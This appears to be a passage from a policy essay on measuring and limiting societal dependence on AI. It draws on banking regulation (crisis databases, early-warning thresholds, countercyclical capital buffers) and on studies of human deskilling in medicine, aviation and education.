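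Markets could price one part of the dependence on AI. An insurer that covered businesses against AI outages would have to estimate how long each customer would need to recover, and could charge more to those with no fallback. Hospitals could pay a staffing agency for the right to call in radiologists at a day's notice. If too many hospitals relied on the same radiologists, a careful agency would raise its price, giving the regulator a warning that the reserve was running short. The regulator might get no such warning if the agency carelessly promised the same radiologists to several hospitals at once, much as First Brands pledged the same collateral twice.

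Neither contract would price the loss of human influence. If an AI system has made a tax office's decisions well for ten years, the office has no financial loss for an insurer to cover. Public offices also have no shareholders who might worry about the loss of human influence.

### Reports from both sides

Regulators could create some of the missing records by requiring both sides of an AI contract to report. Institutions in important sectors would state which tasks they give to AI and who supplies it. AI companies would list their largest institutional customers, and software vendors would state which models their products run on. Regulators could then match these reports against each other, as bank supervisors do with loans.

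Suppose three hospitals buy scan-reading software from three different vendors, and all three products run on the same model. Each hospital might believe that it could switch to another vendor if its own failed. A regulator that matched the hospitals' reports could see that a failure of the model would stop all three products at once, but only if the reports covered the vendors' own suppliers. The EU's form for investment funds doesn't go beyond the first supplier.

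Mendonca and Baily propose a narrower version for finance, in which regulators would identify the AI providers, cloud platforms and chip makers that have become critical to the financial system. They cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88% of the business market for large language models. Regulators can therefore guess which suppliers matter most, but they cannot tell from market share which customers could manage without them.

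The gaps in private credit data suggest that authorities should first agree on common definitions and a standard identifier for each AI model, and get legal permission to share the data they collect. Banks, hospitals and public agencies already file reports, so adding questions about AI to those forms would cost less than starting a new system.

Matching would still cover only formal contracts. To find out who makes the decisions, an inspector could take 50 recent cases and check how long the responsible official had each file open. If an official approved 50 housing applications in 50 minutes, the signatures are little evidence that the official made the decisions. An anonymous survey may be the best way for regulators to measure how many staff use AI on personal accounts, but it would produce a rough estimate that nobody could audit.

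## Setting thresholds without a history of crises

Even if regulators could measure how much of a country's work depends on AI, they would still have to decide how much is too much. Bank supervisors face a similar question about lending, and they answer it partly by looking at what happened before earlier crises.

### Records of banking crises

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, in rich and poor countries alike. An episode qualifies if the banking system shows serious distress, such as runs or heavy losses, and the government responds with at least three of six measures, which include nationalising important banks, guaranteeing bank debts and providing extensive emergency loans. If losses are very severe, for instance if banks with 20% of the system's assets close, the episode qualifies without such a response.

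Laeven and Valencia set these limits by judgement. Three of the 13 episodes they added in 2026 are borderline cases that fall short of the definition, so another economist could reasonably reach a different total.

In the database's median crisis in a high-income country, output over four years fell short of its earlier trend by a total of about 32% of one year's GDP, compared with about 11% in other countries. Laeven and Valencia caution that other shocks may have caused some of these losses.

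Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor compiled a second database, which covers fewer countries over a longer period. It has yearly data on 17 advanced economies since 1870, with 45 variables such as bank credit and mortgage lending, according to NBER's *Jordà-Schularick-Taylor Macrohistory*. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, used a version that ends in 2016 and contains 90 crises in 2,499 country-years (a country-year is one country in one year). Dotsis (2024), in *Sectoral Balances and Financial Crises in the Last 150 years*, used a later release with 18 countries and found 88 crises in 2,391 country-years. In both samples, a crisis began in just under 4% of country-years.

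### Missed crises and false alarms

Economists use these records to build early-warning models. The models estimate how likely a crisis is in the next year or two from indicators such as credit growth or the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. The regulator then needs a threshold at which to act, and each false alarm means restricting banks when no crisis was coming.

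In the earlier example, a low threshold gave warning before 36 of the 40 crises and a high one before 24. Suppose the record also contains 960 calm country-years, and the regulator is considering a threshold between the low and high ones.

| | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises with a warning | 36 | 32 | 24 |
| Crises missed | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms | 300 | 170 | 50 |
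| Total cost if a missed crisis is as bad as 10 false alarms | 340 | 250 | 210 |
| Total cost if it is as bad as 20 | 380 | 330 | 370 |
| Total cost if it is as bad as 50 | 500 | 570 | 850 |

A threshold's total loss is the number of false alarms plus the number of missed crises multiplied by the weight given to each one. The high threshold has the lowest loss if a missed crisis is as bad as 10 false alarms, the middle one if it is as bad as 20, and the low one if it is as bad as 50.

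The middle column is close to what good models achieve. When Bluwstein and colleagues set their models to catch 80% of crises, the best machine-learning model raised false alarms in 18% of calm years, compared with 31% for a standard statistical model. But calm years are so much more common than crises that 170 of the 202 alarms in the middle column are false.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017) show in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* that a threshold chosen because it would have worked best in the past partly reflects accidents in the data. It tends to do worse on new cases, and it shifts whenever economists add another year of data. A country could then get a warning because the threshold had moved, even though its banks were no riskier than before.

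One proposal is to set the threshold from preferences alone. Let p be the probability of a crisis, M the harm from missing one and F the harm from a false alarm. A warning is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, so the threshold for p is F / (F + M). If a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability exceeds 20%.

This formula needs no history of crises, so a government could use it for AI as soon as it had decided how bad each mistake would be. But the method works only if the estimates of p are unbiased, and in finance those estimates come from the crisis record. For gradual disempowerment, a government could set a threshold of 20% and still be unable to tell whether the current probability is 2% or 60%.

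### When the next crisis is different

Even the financial record is thin. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), writing about the use of AI in financial regulation, cite an earlier edition of Laeven and Valencia's database, in which the typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis one year in 43. They think every crisis has the same basic causes: heavy borrowing, a rush for the safest assets under stress, and markets so opaque that firms stop trusting one another. But the details differ each time. In 2008, a crucial detail was that banks had kept certain slices of repackaged subprime mortgages, and regulators understood only afterwards how much this mattered. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an authority that tried to watch for every possible cause would get very many alarms, most of them false.

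The models of Bluwstein and colleagues gave warning of the 2008 crisis, relying mainly on credit growth and on the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Such a warning shows a regulator that a country has become vulnerable. It doesn't identify the mortgage product that will fail, and such details probably can't be predicted, but it is enough to justify asking all banks for more capital.

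A warning system can also miss crises that begin outside the financial sector. Most of the episodes that Laeven and Valencia recently added started with outside shocks, such as the fall in oil prices from late 2014, which hurt banks in Angola, Chad and other oil producers. Regulators who looked only for a credit boom like the one before 2008 could easily have missed them.

### What a record without events can show

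No country has a recorded case of gradual disempowerment by AI, but this is weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of the event is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often use the value of p at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper bound on p. This bound is about 3/n unless n is small.

| Quiet years | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk |
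|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A regulator who starts counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has only about four years to go on and can rule out very little. Even 20 years without a crisis would be compatible with a risk of 14% a year, or a 78% chance of at least one crisis per decade. A record without crises can refute extreme forecasts. If the risk were 50% a year, there would be only a 3% chance of five years without a crisis.

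Counting countries as well as years can make the upper bound on risk far too low. A hundred countries over four years make 400 observations, which would put the bound below 1%. Dotsis's data on 18 countries, for example, contain no banking crises from 1950 to 1973. An economist in 1973 could have counted 432 country-years without a crisis and concluded that the risk was at most 0.7% a year. From 1974 to 2020, the same countries had 25 crises, or about 3% a year, more than four times that bound.

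The calculation fails because the 18 countries shared a monetary system, so their 432 years without a crisis were not independent tests, and because that system then ended. Countries that buy AI from the same few companies do not provide independent tests either.

The bound is even less useful for a one-off process that builds up over time. Suppose AI starts out making 10% of a government's decisions, the share rises by 3 percentage points a year, and the government can no longer take the decisions back once the share passes 75%. After 20 years the share is 70% and nothing has gone wrong. By the formula, the risk is no more than 14% a year, but the share will pass 75% within two years. It was below 75% in all of the first 20 years, so none of them was a test of the danger.

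If people lose their influence permanently, regulators cannot learn from the first case and do better next time, as bank supervisors can after a crisis. The record may also mislead them because of a selection effect. If people who have lost their influence can no longer act on the record, every regulator still able to act will see no such losses in it, however high the risk has been.

### Substitutes for a crisis record

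Bank supervisors also learn from events that fall short of a systemic crisis. The American bank failures of 2023 don't meet Laeven and Valencia's definition of one, but customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, nearly a quarter of its deposits. That figure can help supervisors decide how much cash a bank should be able to raise in a day.

AI outages could provide similar figures for the fallback measures discussed earlier. Suppose that hospitals claim their staff could cover 80% of urgent scans without AI, but they manage only 60% when a model goes offline. The regulator would then know how far to discount such claims, and could require regular drills instead of relying on the claims. But a tax office can get through a six-hour outage by postponing its work, so short outages provide little evidence about how it would handle a six-month failure. Like replacement cost,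 outages also don't show how much influence people have while the AI is running.

Counts of near misses are harder to use, because a regulator needs to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. Aviation regulators can estimate that ratio because planes have crashed. If AI companies report 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, the danger may have doubled, or the companies may have become better at reporting.

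For skills, regulators could study one occupation at a time. If radiologists became less accurate when they read fewer than 40 scans a month without AI, a hospital regulator could make 40 the minimum. Regulators may also be able to use a formal model of skill loss to estimate a level of AI use beyond which a skill keeps declining. But they couldn't use a minimum for radiologists to decide how many returns a tax assessor should check by hand. Recovery would also take longer than a study of one hospital suggests if all hospitals lost a skill together. One hospital can hire from others that have kept the skill, but if none have, there may be nobody left to teach it.

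For political influence, Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue. A researcher could look for the share of public revenue from oil above which governments become less answerable to their citizens. If that share were 50%, a regulator might provisionally treat a country as at risk once half its public revenue no longer depended on people's work. However, political scientists still dispute how much oil weakens accountability. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace, so a threshold based on those states could be too lenient.

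Experts could estimate the probability that the formula of Sarlin and von Schweinitz requires. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%, and the government has decided to act above 5%. It should wait if it uses the median estimate, 2%, but act if it uses the average, about 11%. Weather forecasters can show from their past forecasts how reliable they are, but nobody can do this for an event that has never happened. The government could partly address this by also asking the experts about things that will soon be known, such as how many hospitals will pass next year's drill, and giving more weight to those who get them right. Even so, an expert who is good at predicting drills may be no better than the others at predicting what will happen to a political system.

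Simulation is most reliable where a threshold follows from how a system works. The staffing agency in the earlier example can support ten hospitals at once, so a regulator can work out that an eleventh is too many without waiting for a disaster. A realistic simulation could add travel times, or several agencies that rely on the same staff.

Simulation becomes less reliable when the result depends on how people behave, such as whether officials start to defer to an AI system that is usually right. Financial simulations can at least start from real losses. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) tested capital rules on 100 artificial histories, made by reshuffling ten-year blocks of actual corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011. Someone simulating gradual disempowerment would have to invent the equivalent of those default rates, and could get almost any threshold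 by changing them.

Each of these methods leaves a lot of doubt, so a regulator might set a provisional threshold and schedule a revision. It could require hospitals to cover 80% of urgent scans, review the figure after two years, and commit in advance to raising it if backlogs in real outages harm patients even at hospitals that meet it. Without that commitment, two quiet years could easily become an argument for relaxing the rule, even though they are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 78%.

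A duty to revise a threshold is not enough by itself, as the AI Act's unchanged compute threshold shows. If a rule tightened automatically unless officials decided otherwise, the companies it covers would have less to gain from official inaction. But the rule could become needlessly strict if officials neglected it.

### Simple rules when data are scarce

Some economists instead conclude from the shortage of data that regulators should use simpler rules. Haldane and Madouros cite a study by DeMiguel and colleagues that compared ways of dividing money among investments. The complex method uses past prices to estimate each asset's return and risk and how the assets move together. The simple method puts the same amount into each asset. The complex method needed more than 3,000 months of data, or about 250 years, to do better than the simple one.

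Aikman and colleagues report this figure for 25 assets. With that many, the complex method has to estimate 350 numbers: 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances between pairs of assets. The simple method estimates none.

To explain the result, Aikman and colleagues split the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average because the rule leaves something out. Variance is the error that comes from the rule's dependence on the particular sample of data used to fit it, and noise is the error that no rule can remove. Curves fitted to 30 noisy readings of London's daily temperature over a year illustrate this. A polynomial of degree 3 predicted the rest of the year best. One of degree 10 was so flexible that it fitted the noise in the 30 readings, and it predicted worse than one of degree 2, which was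 too simple to be correct.

The simulated histories gave a similar result for bank capital. A bank that used its own model with five years of data ran out of capital ten times as often as the rules intended, while a bank that used the simple weights of 1988 never ran out. The 1988 weights succeeded partly because they required about 50% more capital, and the model performed better for the riskiest loans. Simple rules therefore do not always work better, even when crises are rare. Bluwstein and colleagues also found that most of their complex models predicted crises better than a standard regression, although they note that Beutel and colleagues found the reverse in 2018 using quarterly data since 1970.

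For decisions that depend on several indicators, Aikman and colleagues recommend "fast-and-frugal trees". These are short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can settle the matter. Doctors use one to decide whether a patient with a suspected heart attack needs intensive care. In the journal version of the paper, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) give an example for large banks:

1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, the bank gets a red flag.
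2. If not, it gets a red flag if its stock-market value is below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets.
3. If it passes both tests, it gets a green flag if it has little wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other financial firms and markets.
4. If it has a lot of wholesale funding, it gets a red flag if its loans exceed 1.4 times its deposits, and a green flag otherwise.

The tree gives the Swiss bank UBS, which needed government support in the crisis, a red flag at the first step because its leverage ratio was 1.7% at the end of 2006. It wrongly gives Wachovia, an American bank with large subprime holdings, a green flag at the last step. Among 116 large banks, the tree gives a red flag to 82% of those that failed, but also to 50% of those that survived. When Aikman and colleagues tested such trees on banks they had not used to build them, the trees did about as well as a standard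 regression.

A tree like this is easy to explain and check, which would be valuable for AI. But its numbers also come from experience. Forty-two of the 116 banks failed, and Aikman and colleagues chose the cut-offs, and largely the indicators too, by how well they separated those banks from the survivors. Haldane and Madouros accept the general point, describing simple rules as "honed by experience". In their example, an adult dog is better than a puppy at catching a frisbee because it has had time to practise.

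Regulators therefore need to learn from fewer crises when a rule is simple, but they still need some. A fixed limit on delegation to AI would have no variance, because nobody would have estimated it from data. But its bias could be of any size, and regulators would have no failures to check it against.

Regulators can base some thresholds on people's needs instead of past failures. If most people who live on unemployment benefits have savings for ten days, the agency that pays them must be able to restore payments within ten days of losing its AI system. A regulator can get that number from a survey of household budgets before any AI system has failed. But such a survey would not show how many of the agency's decisions humans must make to keep control of the rest.

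## Countercyclical buffers and a drift in one direction

Bank supervisors who use the countercyclical capital buffer compare lending with its trend, require banks to hold more capital when lending rises above that trend, and drop the extra requirement in a downturn. This appears to avoid the problem of choosing a permanent limit, because supervisors don't have to decide how much lending an economy can bear. A regulator could monitor dependence on AI in the same way, but the method would work only if the danger from that dependence behaves like a credit boom.

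### From credit to a buffer rate

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a standard calculation in three steps:

1. Divide total credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP. The total includes loans from nonbanks, because a credit boom can hurt banks even if other lenders drove it.
2. Estimate the long-term trend of this ratio and subtract it from the actual ratio. The result is the credit-to-GDP gap.
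3. Turn the gap into a buffer rate, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The rate is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and reaches its maximum of 2.5% at a gap of 10 points.

Between those two points, the rate rises in a straight line:

buffer rate = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If credit is 156% of GDP and its trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the guide's suggested rate is 1.25%. At that rate, a bank with risk-weighted assets of 100 needs another 1.25 of capital.

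Credit tends to outgrow the economy for decades as a financial system develops, and the Committee did not want to treat this slow growth as a danger. It preferred the gap to other indicators partly because subtracting the trend removes that growth. *The countercyclical capital buffer*, from Denmark's Systemic Risk Council, explains that nobody can directly observe the factors that justify a given level of credit, so the trend is used as an approximation.

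Regulators may depart from the guide, and sometimes should, for example if the ratio has risen only because GDP fell. Döme and Sigmund, in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, found that European authorities do not follow it when they set their rates. Even so, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a reply to critics, finds that the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and crises, though it concedes that many of the criticisms have merit.

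### Release in a downturn

Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, while a cut takes effect immediately. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100, must hold capital of 8% plus a buffer of 2%, and holds exactly 10. A recession costs it 2, leaving 8, and for simplicity its risk-weighted assets stay at 100. If the buffer remains in force, the bank can get back to 10% by shrinking those assets to 80. If the regulator releases the buffer, capital of 8 is enough and the bank can keep lending.

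The buffer's main purpose is to preserve credit in this way. It may also restrain a boom by making loans more expensive, which the Basel Committee calls a side benefit.

The pandemic of 2020 was the first downturn in which many countries released the buffer. Others had none to release. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ had reported in November 2019 that only seven of the 19 euro area countries had activated it. It is hard to tell how much lending the releases saved, because governments were guaranteeing business loans at the same time. The pandemic showed more clearly that the credit gap does not predict such shocks.

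Many regulators have since adopted a positive neutral rate, which means they keep the buffer above zero even when risks look normal. Luis de Guindos, then vice-president of the European Central Bank, argued in *Macroprudential policy and research* that authorities need releasable capital in normal times because they face many kinds of shock. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) gives another reason. Some banks are reluctant to run down their other buffers under stress, even though they may legally do so, but they may be more willing to use capital that a regulator has explicitly released.

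The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) counts at least 17 jurisdictions that had adopted a positive neutral rate or were introducing one. Their targets ranged from 0.5% in Greece to 2% in Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Poland. The Dutch central bank based its target mainly on banks' past losses and made it large enough to release in stages. The Bank of England also used stress tests. It had released its buffer after the 2016 vote to leave the EU and again during the pandemic, and could not have built one up in anticipation of either event.

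The Bank of England's *FPC summary and record April 2026* (2026) shows the British buffer rate still at 2%. Ireland's has been 1.5% since June 2024, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Countercyclical Capital Buffer*. Cyprus has required 1.5% since January 2026, according to the Cyprus Mail's *CBC maintains countercyclical capital buffer at 1.5 per cent* (2026), and the Czech National Bank has also left its rate at 1.5%. Both rates are above the 1% neutral rate that the two countries had announced by late 2024.

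None of these rates would have been enough in 2008. The Bank of England's analysis suggests that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting credit.

### A gap that stays at zero

The buffer depends on two assumptions about credit. The first is that danger shows up as a departure from trend, and the second is that a downturn will come in which releasing the buffer helps. The neutral rate relaxes the first, since banks must hold the capital even without a warning sign, but it still depends on the second.

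To test the assumption about trends on AI, take the government from the earlier example, which starts with AI making 10% of its decisions and adds 3 percentage points a year. The Basel Committee calculates its trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical tool that chooses the trend line with the smallest value of

sum of (actual − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

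The left-hand sum penalises a trend that departs from the data, and the right-hand sum penalises one that bends. The Committee sets λ at 400,000 for quarterly data, so the trend bends very slowly. But a share that rises by the same amount every year follows a straight line. A trend that matches this line exactly makes both sums zero, so the gap is also zero.

The Committee notes that regulators could use a simple moving average instead. The reading would differ but be no more useful. The table compares the two methods, using the average of the latest five years.

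| Year | Share of decisions made by AI | Gap with the Basel trend | Gap with a five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0 | 6 points |
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 6 points |
| 15 | 55% | 0 | 6 points |
| 20 | 70% | 0 | 6 points |

If the government copied the bank formula, using the Basel trend would give no buffer in any year, and using the five-year average would give 1.25% every year. Either way, the buffer would be the same for a government that makes three-quarters of its own decisions as for one that makes fewer than a third.

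Real adoption will be less regular, and a gap measure would detect a sudden acceleration. But new technologies often spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The gap would then widen as adoption sped up, and shrink and eventually turn negative as adoption slowed. Controls tied to the gap would therefore be loosest when dependence was close to its peak.

The Committee deliberately chose a filter that ignores slow growth. There is a reasonable case for this in banking, because a richer economy can support more credit. Using the same filter for AI would mean assuming that whatever has been happening is sustainable, which is the point in dispute.

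### No downturn to release it in

A bank can use a released buffer because it already has the capital. Similarly, a regulator could require a hospital to keep a large reserve of radiologists in normal times, then let it fall below that requirement during an AI outage while those radiologists read scans. The idea therefore transfers fairly well to sudden failures. It transfers less well to extra audits or safety tests, because cancelling a future audit doesn't give anyone the means to cope with a current failure.

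A slow loss of influence offers no comparable moment to release a buffer. After a credit boom, borrowers repay or default and new lending dries up, so the excess shrinks, however painfully. But the delegated share stays at its peak when delegation stops growing. Relaxing the rules at that point would make further delegation easier without helping anyone recover from past delegation.

### Mehta's Capability Surge Index

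Mehta's countercyclical controls for AI use a Capability Surge Index in place of the credit-to-GDP gap. The index measures how fast total Effective Compute-at-Risk is growing across the most important AI companies. Two faster signals supplement it: whether models have crossed thresholds in tests for dangerous capabilities, and how steeply their scores on standard agent tasks are rising. During a surge, companies face tighter controls, such as more audits or limits on how fast they deploy models.

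Mehta argues that the rate of AI progress varies even though capabilities only go up, in answer to the objection that AI has no cycle. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was large, for example, and later generations progressed at a different pace. Controls that tighten during a surge could discourage companies from racing when they are most tempted to. Mehta concedes that the index cannot distinguish a real acceleration from competitive racing or from ideas spreading between companies. The credit gap has a similar limitation, since it cannot distinguish a dangerous boom from healthy financial development. Both measures are meant to make officials explain their decisions in public, and officials keep the final say.

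This is a good defence of the index as a tool against racing, because evaluators need time to test new models and have the least time during a surge. The defence is much weaker if the concern is how much people depend on AI. Suppose total Effective Compute-at-Risk rises from 100 to 200 in one year and to 220 in the next. Growth falls from 100% to 10%, so the index indicates calm, even though the total is higher than ever.

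The Basel Committee rejected a similar signal for banks. House and share prices rise above trend before a crisis, but the gap tends to narrow well before banks get into trouble, so a rule based on it would release the buffer too early.

The general difficulty is that a trigger on the rate of change cannot limit a level. If controls tighten only when the delegated share rises by more than 4 points a year, the share can rise by 4 points every year without ever setting them off. The time it takes to reach a given level is

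years = (level − starting share) / yearly rise

A government that starts at 10% and adds 4 percentage points a year passes 75% in just over 16 years. Mehta argues that companies would find a moving threshold harder to game than a fixed one, which is probably true of the timing of individual releases. But a moving threshold doesn't help against steady growth, because that growth becomes part of the trend.

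Mehta's tests for dangerous capabilities are an exception, since they trigger tighter controls as soon as a model crosses a set capability level, however slowly it got there. But a regulator concerned with delegation would need a similar trigger based on the tasks people have stopped doing themselves.

### Do rules that relax last longer?

Mehta also argues that rules that visibly relax when progress slows are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten. This matters because a rule against a slow drift may have to last for decades.

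Recent events in Britain give this some support. In October 2026, HM Treasury pressed the Bank of England committee that sets the buffer for further changes to capital requirements, especially where requirements for domestic lending overlap (*Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026). A month later the Bank announced a consultation on lowering those requirements, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The neutral buffer, which regulators can release, stayed at 2%, so the proposed cuts would fall on other parts of the framework.

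But this is one country's decision, and the buffer has survived elsewhere partly because regulators have not used it. It was set at zero in 12 of 19 euro area countries, so banks there had little to lobby against. An AI rule could also survive because regulators barely use it, in which case it would have little effect.

### Four rules for a drift

A regulator can limit a level, or at least slow its rise, in several ways. The table applies four of them to the same government in two cases. Without intervention, the share would keep rising by 3 points a year in one case and level off at 50% in the other. The numbers are illustrative.

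| Rule | If the share would keep rising | If it would level off at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 60% | Delegation stops at 60% in year 17 | The rule never applies |
| Fallback requirement that grows with the share | The requirement reaches its maximum in year 17, and delegation continues | The requirement stays at its year-14 level |
| Speed limit of 1 point a year | The share reaches 75% in year 65 instead of year 22 | The share reaches 50% in year 40 instead of year 14 |
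| Permission needed for each increase, reviewed every five years | Depends on the reviewers | Reviews end when the government asks for no more |

A ceiling is the only one of these that reliably stops the drift, provided the regulator can tell who really makes each decision. It also does little harm if dependence levels off below it. The best objection is that dependence may be benign. People rely on electricity far more than they did a century ago, and a legal limit on that reliance would have done enormous harm. If an AI system assesses tax returns more accurately than people do, a 60% ceiling forces the tax office to make avoidable mistakes with the other 40%. A government could reduce this harm by applying ceilings only to decisions where human judgement matters for its own sake, such as imprisoning people or changing the law.

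Hospitals respond to their reliance on electricity by keeping generators, which suggests a ratchet: a requirement that tightens as dependence grows and doesn't loosen just because growth has paused. The bank formula can serve here if the regulator feeds it the level instead of the gap. Suppose an institution needs no fallback until AI makes 20% of its decisions, and must be able to cover 80% of the work by hand once the share reaches 60%. In between, the requirement rises in a straight line:

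required cover = 80% × (share − 20) / 40

At a share of 40%, the institution must be able to cover 40% of the work, and at 50% it must be able to cover 60%. A gap measure would require nothing in either case. The requirement should fall again if people take work back, since otherwise the institution gains nothing from the change.

If dependence proves benign, a ratchet costs money but does not forbid anything. Like replacement cost, its main weakness is that it protects people's ability to do the work but not their say in decisions. Mehta's political point also applies fairly strongly, because the cost is highest when the reserve staff have had the least to do for years.

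A speed limit doesn't require anyone to know which level is dangerous. In the example, the share takes 43 years to reach 75% under the limit, and in that time researchers could study the effects and voters could change their minds. But the delay helps only if people use it, and a speed limit alone doesn't change the level the share eventually reaches. If dependence would have levelled off harmlessly, the limit just postpones the benefits by 26 years. It may also encourage delegation, because an office that fears losing its yearly allowance has a reason to use all of it. Mehta describes a related problem: companies that expect stricter rules after a milestone hurry to reach it first.

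Scheduled reviews leave more room for learning. Every five years, the government would have to justify delegating more decisions to AI. As evidence, it might let officials decide a sample of cases without AI, and document how often they had overruled the system and with what result. If it failed to justify an increase, the share of decisions delegated to AI would stay the same.

Mehta proposes sunset clauses for the AI regulator's own powers, so that they lapse unless the legislature renews them. This is a sensible protection against a regulator that abuses its position. But if limits on delegation lapsed in the same way, a distracted legislature would permit unlimited delegation by failing to renew them. If the permission to delegate further lapsed instead, the share delegated would stay the same when the legislature failed to act.

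Critics could reasonably reply that nobody can prove further delegation is safe, so a strict reviewer would block harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A lenient reviewer, however, could approve a very large increase in stages. At 3 points a year, the government asks for 15 more points at each review, and four approvals take it from 10% to 70%. Each request looks much like the last, and a reviewer who compares only those two is again measuring departures from a trend. The reviewer could instead compare every request with the share in a fixed starting year, and ask whether the government would have accepted the whole increase if someone had proposed it at once.

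## Loss of human skill and whether it can be reversed

If a reviewer decides that an office has delegated too much to AI, people must be able to take over the work again. A rule requiring hospitals to be able to read 80% of urgent scans without AI also assumes that radiologists who rarely read scans unaided can still do it well. Whether they can depends on how fast people lose and relearn skills.

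Some losses of skill are harder to reverse than others. A loss can be undone with time and money if people can regain the skill through practice, or if employers can hire others who have kept it. Recovery takes a generation if so few skilled people remain that a profession has to train new ones and wait until they can teach others. It is impossible if nobody is left to teach the skill and nobody can rediscover it, or if the people who want it back no longer have the power to get it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, similarly distinguish catastrophes that allow eventual recovery from those after which humanity never regains its full potential. Delegating to an AI system doesn't by itself make a loss permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

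### Doctors and pilots without their tools

The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the tool was on some days and off others, at random. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

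The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, so they did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below their unaided rate before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A change in patients or workload would also explain the 25.3% figure, and so might chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most.

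A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023 and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI kept a higher detection rate in the rooms without it, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

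*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate of those working with it. The letter suggests that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, a regulator who tracked only the adenoma detection rate would see stable skill while doctors got worse at finding invasive cancers.

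*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Neither the Polish nor the Japanese centres permanently removed the AI, so their results cannot show how quickly a lost skill would return.

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even if they seldom practised, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*. They had lost proficiency in some mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Haslbeck and Hoermann, however, tested 126 pilots on a manual landing approach and concluded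 in *Flying the Needles* (2016) that automation erodes fine motor control.

Office work may resemble the pilots' mental tasks more than their manual ones. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Skills that people never acquire

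Beginners who rely on AI may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in maths classes. Some practised with a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that encouraged them to work through the problem, and some without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the standard chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutoring version. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

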